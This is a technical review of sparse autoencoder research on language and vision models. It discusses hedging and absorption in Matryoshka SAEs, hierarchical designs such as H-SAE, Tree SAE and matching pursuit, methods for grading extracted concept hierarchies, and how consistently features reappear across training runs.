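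Hedging matters least when a latent is used to detect a parent feature. The child never occurs without the parent, so a parent latent that includes some of the child's direction still fires in the right cases, though with a different strength. Hedging also barely lowers the score for matching true directions, since the latent's similarity to the parent in the first example is 0.97. This may be why Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in the synthetic tests of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, even though those SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. Hedging matters more for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, because adding a hedged "animal" direction also adds a little of the "bird" and "fish" directions.

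Nabeshima's argument also doesn't justify the changes to the child latents. Suppose each of two children is present in 20% of the parent's cases, again never together. The best single latent has a direction proportional to $\mathbf{p} + 0.22\,\mathbf{c}_1 + 0.22\,\mathbf{c}_2$. On a token with activation $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$, it writes $1.11\,\mathbf{p} + 0.25\,\mathbf{c}_1 + 0.25\,\mathbf{c}_2$. To complete the reconstruction, the first child's latent has to write

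$$-0.11\,\mathbf{p} + 0.75\,\mathbf{c}_1 - 0.25\,\mathbf{c}_2.$$

Nabeshima had proposed this kind of correction to explain why child latents contain negative amounts of each other. The calculation also accounts for two observations that Nabeshima left unexplained. Parent latents fire more strongly when a child is present because their directions are partly aligned with the child's, and child latents contain a slightly negative amount of the parent because this corrects the excess.

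This distortion is hard to detect without knowing the true features, because the correction is always perpendicular to the parent latent's direction and the two children's corrections point partly away from each other. Bussmann and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka latents are less similar to their closest neighbours is therefore good evidence against shared directions but weak evidence about hedging.

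*SAE++* (2026) raises the related concern that an error in an early latent affects every longer prefix that reuses it. It proves that the same number of mistakes can produce a larger total error in a Matryoshka SAE than in the paper's own design, which doesn't reuse directions across levels. But this total counts an early latent's error again at each level, and the latent occurs only once in the full dictionary, which most analysts use.

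### Strong children and close neighbours

The lean becomes much larger if the child's component is stronger than the parent's. With a child of strength *s* relative to the parent, the angle for a single latent satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2qs}{1-qs^2}.$$

When an elephant component is present in 10% of the parent's cases, the latent's similarity to "elephant" is 0.11 if the component is as strong as the parent, 0.29 if it is twice as strong, and 0.65 if it is three times as strong. In the last case, the latent represents the two features almost equally.

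As the earlier elephant example showed, an even stronger child can reverse the order, so that a latent that writes both features comes before one for the parent alone. This happens when

$$s^2 > \frac{1}{q} - 1.$$

Chanin, who raised this problem in a comment on Nabeshima's post, thought it might never happen in a real language model. A rare child feature would have to be very strong to cause it. If "short" accounts for 1% of words beginning with S, the component specific to "short" would have to be about ten times as strong as the letter's. In the absorption example from Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the letter latent, which is probably not enough.

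Neighbouring latents have the opposite problem, because random prefixes rarely separate them. In Nabeshima's SAEs with 25,000 latents, evenly spread prefix lengths would put a boundary between two given neighbours in about one batch in 2,800. Most of the actual lengths were short, so they separated later neighbours even less often. Nabeshima suspected that this allows absorption when a child occurs about as often as its parent does without it, probably because latents that fire equally often tend to end up side by side. Using more prefixes seemed unlikely to help. The latents looked similar at a quick glance with 100 prefixes per batch, and slight hedging remained in the small synthetic test even with every possible prefix.

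Which distortion affects a parent and child latent therefore depends largely on how far apart they are in the ordering. Close neighbours behave as in an ordinary SAE and are prone to absorption, while a parent far ahead of its child is prone to hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

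### When a parent replaces its children

The analysis in *HiPACE* of when a shared parent latent replaces its children also covers Matryoshka SAEs. As before, each of *K* children has a direction $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, made up of the parent direction and a perpendicular child-specific part. With *k* children active, the condition that Zhang and colleagues derive for an ordinary SAE is that the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds

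$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

They predict that a Matryoshka SAE loses the children's specific parts at a lower $\lambda$. If the shortest prefix contains one latent and its direction is exactly $\mathbf{v}$, the parent is already in the dictionary. A latent for one child's specific part then removes an error of $\alpha^2$, so the SAE uses it only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. With two children active, the Matryoshka SAE would lose the specific parts at any $\lambda$ between $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, where an ordinary SAE would keep them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the low absorption scores of Matryoshka SAEs, because those scores measure failures of parent latents to fire when they should, not missing child latents.

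The prediction depends on the first latent being aligned with $\mathbf{v}$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this needs an extra assumption, such as centring the data by subtracting the average activation. Centring doesn't help, however. For centred data, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is proportional to the sum of $(\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i)(\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i)^\top$ over all the children. That eigenvector is proportional to

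$$\mathbf{v} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{r}_i.$$

Without centring, the matrix has an extra term for the average activation. This term points in the same direction, so the eigenvector is unchanged. With or without centring, the first latent is tilted towards all the children, which is another instance of hedging. Its similarity to $\mathbf{v}$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2/K}$. For eight children with $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ this is 0.98, so the assumption is nearly right, but for four children with $\alpha = 1$ it is only 0.89.

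The lean also changes the threshold for an ordinary SAE. A parent latent with the best direction leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k(1-k/K)$ instead of $\alpha^2 k$, because it already supplies a fraction $k/K$ of each active child's specific part. The threshold becomes

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k\,(1-k/K)}{k-1}.$$

With two of eight children active, it falls from $2\alpha^2$ to $1.5\alpha^2$. In the Matryoshka SAE, a latent for one child's specific part now removes only about $0.56\alpha^2$. The Matryoshka threshold is still lower, but neither threshold has the value Zhang and colleagues predict.

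Their synthetic check matched the original threshold to within about 5% in all 30 settings. But it computed the losses of the two dictionaries directly, with the parent fixed at $\mathbf{v}$, so it didn't test whether training would find a better parent direction. They also trained TopK SAEs, which switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Training may not find the lowest-loss dictionary, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also makes this distinction for nested features.

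The evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues studied 50 families of related words in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They preregistered a prediction that the correlation between a family's estimated threshold and how often one latent dominated its members would be −0.6 or lower. The observed correlation was +0.41, which they attribute largely to differences in family size. After this prediction failed, they developed a new measure based on decoder directions and fixed it before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

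They also rule out hedging because the latents' encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned, with a median similarity of 0.94, but this doesn't follow. Hedging as *Feature Hedging* defines it tilts the encoder and decoder together, so a strongly hedged latent's directions would also be closely aligned.

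## Dictionaries that build the parent–child relation into the architecture

A Matryoshka SAE tends to place "animal" before "bird" but does not record that "bird" is a child of "animal". Some designs store each latent's parent in the SAE. Matching pursuit instead changes how the encoder selects latents, which is intended to make general and specific directions separate on their own.

### A gate on the child latent

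Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed the simplest way to store the relation, which they call a directed-tree decoder. Every latent keeps its own direction, and the decoder still adds up the contributions, but a child can be active only if its parent is. If $f_c$ is the child's ordinary value, its gated value is

$$f_c^* = \begin{cases} f_c & \text{if } f_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

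A latent with no parent is the root of a tree, and no other latent gates it. Each child has only one path to its root, so an analyst can interpret a whole tree as one feature with several dimensions, without considering how it interacts with other trees. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected most trees to be shallow. They wanted the gate mainly because it allows a shorter code, and they did not train an SAE with it.

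The gate rules out complete absorption between a parent and its assigned child. If "starts with E" doesn't fire on an elephant token, "elephant" can't fire either. But the gate depends only on whether the parent fires, not on how strongly, so partial absorption is still possible. On the elephant token $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the parent latent can fire at $1-\delta$ while the child latent contributes $\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}$. The final reconstruction error and L0 are the same whether the parent fires strongly or barely fires, so the loss needs another term to keep the parent strong.

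### A small dictionary under each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained a two-level hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They based it on earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a sum, so that "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing directions for one parent concept lie in a space of only a few dimensions.

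An H-SAE therefore has an ordinary TopK dictionary of parents and a small separate dictionary for each parent's children. The forward pass has four steps:

1. The top-level encoder selects the *k* strongest parents.
2. For each selected parent *j*, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects the activation into that parent's small space, which has four dimensions when there are 16 children.
3. A small encoder in that space keeps the single strongest child.
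4. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, maps the child's contribution back, and the decoder adds everything up.

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{selected}} \Big( z_j\mathbf{d}_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\mathbf{x}\big) \Big)$$

Keeping only one active child per parent suits mutually exclusive features such as dog breeds, but it prevents two independent children of the same parent from firing together. The small dictionaries run only for selected parents, so they add very little compute.

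The main part of the loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Two small penalties discourage overlap between parents and large latent values. The main part is a Matryoshka loss with two prefixes, in which the short one has a tenth of the weight of the long one. On the elephant token, a parent that fires at $1-\delta$ adds only $0.1\delta^2$ to the loss, so there is little pressure to keep it at full strength.

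Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. They compared the H-SAEs with TopK SAEs but not with Matryoshka SAEs. The H-SAEs had less absorption on the first-letter task, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. They also reconstructed activations better, partly because they can use more latents. With *k* = 32, each selected parent can activate one child, so an H-SAE can use up to 64 latents per token, twice as many as the TopK SAE.

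Muchane and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs use the same latents for the same meaning in different languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French passages shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE. The gains were similar for the other language pairs. This suggests that the parents are somewhat more general, but more than half of the strongest latents differed between English and French.

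### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* combines the gate with an equally weighted Matryoshka loss. Its latents are in two or four tiers, and each prefix ends where a tier does. Each latent has one parent, which is either a latent in any earlier tier or an imaginary root that is always on. The short prefixes have full weight, so they protect a parent as well as they do in a Matryoshka SAE. The tree adds the gate and the assignment of children to parents.

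A fixed assignment would leave many children under parents that rarely fire, where they get no training, so the SAE periodically reassigns inactive children. Each parent has a capacity, which is the total loss on the tokens where it fires. The rule assigns children so that the smallest capacity per child is as large as possible. For example, if three parents have capacities of 12, 6 and 3 and there are four children to place, three go to the first parent and one to the second, which gives capacities per child of 4 and 6. Halfway through training, any children that are still inactive move to the root and can fire freely.

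*Tree SAE* also questions the usual way of finding parents after training, which is to look for latents that fire whenever the child does. In one example, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fires weakly on party names. It fires on every token that activates a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", so it passes as that latent's parent even though the two concepts are unrelated. A latent with no clear meaning that fires on 20% of all tokens passes as the parent of many others.

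The proposed remedy is a second condition on the decoder directions. A linear probe learns to detect when the child fires, and its direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ stands for the child's concept. The pair's score is

$$\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

so both latents have to contribute to that concept. Direction alone would not be enough either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" is closer to the probe for "Monday" than the time latent is.

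The main experiments use layer 5 of GPT-2, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. The evaluation samples 100 parents and counts the candidate pairs whose decoder directions are both among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had a substantially larger share of these pairs than Matryoshka, TopK or matching pursuit SAEs. Searching a Tree SAE for latents that fire together worked almost as well as reading its stored tree, so most of the advantage seems to come from how the gate shapes the latents during training rather than from the stored tree itself.

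However, this measure may favour parents that mix in a child's direction. A probe that separates elephants from all other tokens can rely mostly on the elephant-specific direction $\mathbf{c}$. A latent that points exactly along "starts with E" could then miss the top five, while one that also points partly towards "elephant" would be more likely to make it.

On the standard tests, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and similar automated interpretability scores. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their decoder directions overlapped slightly more. With 6,144 latents, they did better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and overlap, and with 49,152 the two were about equal. The similar absorption scores make sense because both designs use the same kind of loss.

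The main drawback is inactive latents. In one four-tier SAE, reassigning children reduced the share of inactive latents in the third tier from 8% to almost zero. But that run used an auxiliary loss in every tier. The main experiments used the loss only in the first tier, which improved reconstruction but left more latents inactive. *Tree SAE* reports that its SAEs have more inactive latents than other designs and suggests a softer gate as a possible solution.

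### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, left the parents unstated and replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. It starts from the activation minus the bias, $\mathbf{r}_0=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}$, and repeats three operations:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j\ \mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t-1}, \qquad z_t = \mathbf{d}_{j_t}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_t = \mathbf{r}_{t-1}-z_t\,\mathbf{d}_{j_t}.$$

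Each step finds the direction that best matches what remains, measures its strength and subtracts it. After *T* steps, the reconstruction is the sum of the subtracted pieces plus the bias, and training reduces the remaining error.

The remainder $\mathbf{r}_t$ is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, so a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to that direction can have a similarity of at most 0.44 to the remainder. This pushes successive choices towards perpendicular directions. Costa and colleagues expected this to suit hierarchies in which parents and children are perpendicular while siblings may overlap. The latents their SAEs selected overlapped less with each other than those selected by standard SAEs, although their dictionaries as a whole overlapped more.

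They tested the design on 11 synthetic parent features, three of which had three children each, for 20 features in total. The L1 and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave each sibling negative components of the others, a distortion that hedging also produces. Only matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity between siblings, and it too failed when the siblings were very similar.

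Its selection rule does not itself prevent absorption, though. Suppose the dictionary contains the clean parent $\mathbf{p}$ and a merged direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. On the elephant token $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the activation's inner products with these directions are 1 and 1.41. The encoder picks the merged latent first. This leaves no residual, so the parent does not fire. Merging also frees a step for another feature, just as it frees a place in a TopK SAE. In the synthetic tree, the parents exclude one another, so a freed step may have had nothing else to represent.

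In the GPT-2 experiments in *Tree SAE*, as on SynthSAEBench, good reconstruction did not come with good latents. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the designs tested, but it did worse than even TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret.

### Extracting and grading a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these designs on images. The team trained six kinds of SAE on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image part of Gemma 4, each with about 6,144 latents, 64 of them active. The six were TopK, H-SAE, matching pursuit, EWG-SAE (which has separate groups with different sparsity penalties), the dictionary-nested Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, and the activity-nested Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues.

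Only the H-SAE comes with a list of parents, so they extracted a hierarchy from the others. For CLIP and DINOv2, they recorded activations on 500,000 images and discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20. They then drew a link from latent *p* to latent *c* if *p* was active for at least 90% of *c*'s total activation:

$$\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}:\,f_p,f_c>0} f_c(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} f_c(\mathbf{x})} \ge 0.9.$$

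Next they removed roots with fewer than five descendants and latents whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. Finally, they deleted direct links between latents that were already connected by a longer path. For example, if "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" to "owl", the direct link from "animal" to "owl" is redundant. In the resulting graph, a latent can have several parents.

They graded each graph with seven measures:

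| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Average similarity of the images that activate a latent, weighted by activation |
| Abstractness | Share of links in which the parent has lower monosemanticity than the child |
| Sibling similarity | Similarity between the typical images of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
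| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, on images where any child fires |

They checked the first three measures on the known hierarchy of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, treating membership of a class as an on/off activation. The parent was less monosemantic than the child in 94% of links, and sibling similarity was 0.86. The abstractness measure therefore gives sensible results, although this is an easy test because a parent class contains the child's images along with others. The check doesn't cover the last four measures, since class labels have no activation strengths and a member of a child class always belongs to the parent class.

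The graphs for CLIP differed a great deal in size:

| Design | Variance unexplained | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 10.7% | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by activity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
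| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the ordinary TopK SAE had a sensible hierarchy covering about a third of its latents, with children more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But its parents often fired without any child, and EWG-SAE was no better.

The activity-nested Matryoshka SAE had the deepest graph and generally the best scores for how parents and children fire together. One of its trees goes from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. Another puts swimming pools and billiards under "pool", which reflects the captions CLIP learned from. But part of the graph's depth comes from near-duplicates. For about 1,700 latents, the closest sibling fired on more than half of the images that activated either. Such pairs score well on firing together but don't add a level of meaning.

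The dictionary-nested Matryoshka SAE scored better than TopK on firing together overall, but its latents were mostly abstract, and its abstractness score was close to chance. Its set-up may be partly responsible, since about 1% of its latents were active at a time, compared with 0.06% in the main SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, and its shortest prefix had only 96 latents. The result doesn't show that nested dictionaries behave this way in language models.

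Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but produced no graph, because its encoder seldom selects similar latents together. Grandien and colleagues obtained a graph of about 500 latents with a different linking rule, but the parent was more general than the child in only 3% of links and fired on only 12% of the images where the child fired.

### Soft absorption

The extraction step hides ordinary absorption. If a parent latent doesn't fire when its child does, the pair fails the 90% rule and there is no link to evaluate. Among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues found a milder problem they call soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

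They measured it by activation dominance and conditional correlation. The TopK SAE scored low on both. The Matryoshka SAEs did better but were still affected. In the H-SAE, the parent and child always fire together by design, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated. This might be expected because the gate ignores strength and the loss gives parents little weight. The average correlation was positive in every design, but each design had many parents with a negative correlation.

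The Matryoshka loss penalizes soft absorption only weakly, because slightly weakening a parent adds very little error. Hedging makes a parent fire more strongly when its child is present, so the two distortions may also partly hide each other.

Factors other than absorption can affect both measures. A child can be stronger than its parent just because the network represents it more strongly, as with "short" and "starts with S" in Gemma-2-2B. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an image that clearly shows an egg, but one that may not be a chicken's. If all activations have about the same length, even clean latents can be negatively correlated, because a stronger component in one direction leaves less for the others. Grandien and colleagues do not report what correlation to expect without absorption, so the scores can't show how much of the effect comes from SAE training. Synthetic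 data with known feature strengths could separate the two causes.

### Imposing a hierarchy or recovering one

Imposing a hierarchy guarantees that a child never fires without its parent, but not that the pair is meaningful. In Grandien and colleagues' H-SAE, the parents were often coherent, such as kitchens and living rooms, while the children had no clear theme. Nearly all the children were less specific than their parents by the monosemanticity measure. However, this H-SAE had only 361 parents and selected 32 of them (9%) for every image. The largest H-SAEs of Muchane and colleagues selected only about 0.2% of their parents, and they seemed to have sensible children, such as "divorce" and "engagement" under "marriage". The failure may therefore come partly from having too few parents.

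A recovered hierarchy fits whatever the SAE has learned, but the rule used to link latents can produce false links when latents fire weakly or very often. The rule also can't restore a link that absorption has removed. The graph of the dictionary-nested Matryoshka SAE included only a sixth of its latents.

Imposed hierarchies also have difficulty because many concepts have more than one parent. "Elephant" belongs under both "animal" and "starts with E", but a tree allows only one of them. If the elephant latent is under "animal", the gate doesn't keep "starts with E" active on elephants, so the elephant latent can still absorb that direction. In a Tree SAE, the multi-tier loss still protects the second parent if it is in an earlier tier. An H-SAE can learn two elephant latents, one under each parent, but then it has no single latent for elephants.

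Latents with more than one parent are common in the recovered graphs. In the activity-nested SAE for CLIP, about 2,970 latents have at least one parent, and these have 2.1 parents on average, compared with 1.8 in the dictionary-nested SAE. A tree allows each latent only one parent, so it could keep only about half the links in either case. Some of the extra parents are probably near-duplicates of each other, so the true loss would be smaller.

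Gating a child by all its parents would avoid having to choose just one and could also shorten the code. Suppose "animal" holds for 20% of tokens, "starts with E" for 10%, both for 2% and "elephant" for 1%. Sending "elephant" only when both parents fire takes 0.020 bits per token, compared with 0.047 if it depends on "starts with E" alone and 0.057 if it depends on "animal" alone. But the child would then fail to fire whenever either parent failed to fire, so a mistake in one parent would affect more of the dictionary. Grandien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which training fixes the upper levels of the hierarchy and leaves the lower ones to be discovered afterwards.

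## Whether a dictionary's features have a stable identity

A hierarchy of latents, whether imposed during training or recovered afterwards, describes only one trained dictionary. Retraining the SAE with a different width or random starting point produces different latents, and an analyst has to decide whether the new "animal" latent is the same as the old one. If few latents reappeared, even a careful label for one of them would describe the training run more than the network. Matryoshka and minimum-description-length SAEs both aim at better features, so it matters whether those features are also more reproducible.

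### Three tests of sameness

Researchers can compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, by the correlation of their activations on a sample of text, or by how the model's predictions change when each latent is set to zero. Most compare decoder directions because this requires no text, and they usually count two latents as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7.

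The tests can disagree when one of the latents has been absorbed. Suppose one dictionary has an intact latent for female words, and in another the corresponding latent stays silent on "Lily". Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for female words and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction specific to "Lily", perpendicular and of length one. In the first dictionary, the two latents write $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. In the second, the "Lily" latent writes both directions. If 5% of tokens are female words and 1% are "Lily", the comparisons give these results:

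| Test | The two "female words" latents | The two "Lily" latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | 1 | 0.71 |
| Encoder similarity | 0.71 | 1 |
| Correlation of on/off activations | 0.89 | 1 |
| Zeroing the latent on "she" | Same effect | No effect in either |
| Zeroing the latent on "Lily" | Only the intact one has an effect | The absorbing one also removes "female" |

The two "female words" latents have identical decoder directions, but only the intact one shows that the model treats "Lily" as a female name. Deleting one "Lily" latent affects the model differently from deleting the other, even though their activations are identical. Even a strict rule that requires a similarity of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder accepts both pairs as matches. It would reject the first pair only if the general latent had lost at least two names, which would lower the encoder similarity to 0.58.

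In practice, the tests agree on most latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2 and found that, for pairs of latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with a decoder similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. But "Lily" makes up a small share of female words, so neither result would reveal much about exceptions of this kind. Comparing decoder directions therefore largely misses the fault that the Matryoshka loss was designed to correct.

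### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. To compare them, they developed stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched dictionary includes it twice.

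Decoder similarity predicted fairly well whether adding a latent from the larger SAE would reduce the smaller SAE's error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce it. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents and the others reconstruction latents. When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 (43%) were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so a good part of its advantage came from rearranging information that the smaller one already represented.

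Novel latents show that a small dictionary is incomplete, which is compatible with a fixed set of true features that a larger dictionary covers better. Reconstruction latents fit that idea less well, because some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. The meta-SAE test also split a latent for Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. Larger dictionaries therefore add missing features but also merge features that smaller ones kept separate, so no width is clearly the right one.

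The 43% depends on the cut-off. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that a similarity cut-off of 0.4 separated novel from reconstruction latents better than 0.7, so the same similarity can mean different things in different models. They also used an L1 penalty, which encourages merging, in their GPT-2 SAEs, and they did not stitch Matryoshka SAEs.

### Changing only the random seed

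Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, later found much less overlap. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the total similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

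With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

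Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption is not the main cause of low overlap, because absorption worsens with fewer active latents and longer training, and overlap rose in both cases. The effect of width is consistent with absorption, however, and decoder similarity would miss many absorbed parents anyway.

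Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also tested other designs:

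| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than deleting unstable ones, even though they deleted four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

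An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in unrelated directions and another 20 in a single shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 on nearly every run. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 25%, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different seeds cover much the same part of activation space. That part has an effective size of roughly 60% of all dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. Stronger evidence is that a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one SAE did almost as well on SAEs from other seeds.

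A control experiment suggests that stability reflects something about the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents nearly disappeared, although automated interpretability scores could remain high.

### How consistent is consistent?

Song and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from different measurements. They compute MCC, the average similarity of features matched one-to-one, between two learned dictionaries rather than between a learned dictionary and the true features. TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M reached an MCC of 0.80.

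This contradicts Paulo and Belrose's 42% less directly than it seems to, because it is an average over all pairs, while the 42% counts only pairs that pass a strict cut-off. In the TopK comparison by Song and colleagues, about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58 despite the high average. They also used dictionaries half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, compared only decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest, so a figure for a whole dictionary depends on how many rare latents it contains.

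The studies disagree about which design is most stable. Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all found high agreement for L1 SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the best agreement for TopK and BatchTopK. The L1 SAEs in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average and could explain part of the difference. Nobody has tested all the designs under one protocol with both measures.

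### Do Matryoshka SAEs agree better across seeds?

The limited evidence does not suggest that the Matryoshka loss makes a dictionary more reproducible as a whole. In Song and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-160M, a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE was less consistent across seeds than the ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test a Matryoshka SAE. Their related HierarchicalTopK design nests the most active latents for each input, as the CLIP version of Zaigrajew and colleagues does, so its better stability is weak evidence about nested dictionaries.

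Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give separate results for fixed and random prefixes. They propose an Ordered SAE, in which every latent ends a prefix of its own, so that training has to settle the position of each latent and not just its group. They first tested it on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time:

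| Design | Agreement between seeds | Match to true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

These data have no parent or child features, so they do not test the case the Matryoshka loss was designed for. The ordinary SAE may also have been poorly trained. In a second synthetic experiment, following Song and colleagues' set-up, ordinary, Matryoshka and Ordered SAEs all matched the true directions at about 0.9 when the features occurred about equally often.

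Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using nine seeds. The Ordered SAE had the most reproducible order. Its early latents agreed well across seeds, but its later latents agreed so poorly that both Matryoshka versions had higher average agreement. The experiment included no ordinary SAE, so it can't show whether nesting itself helps.

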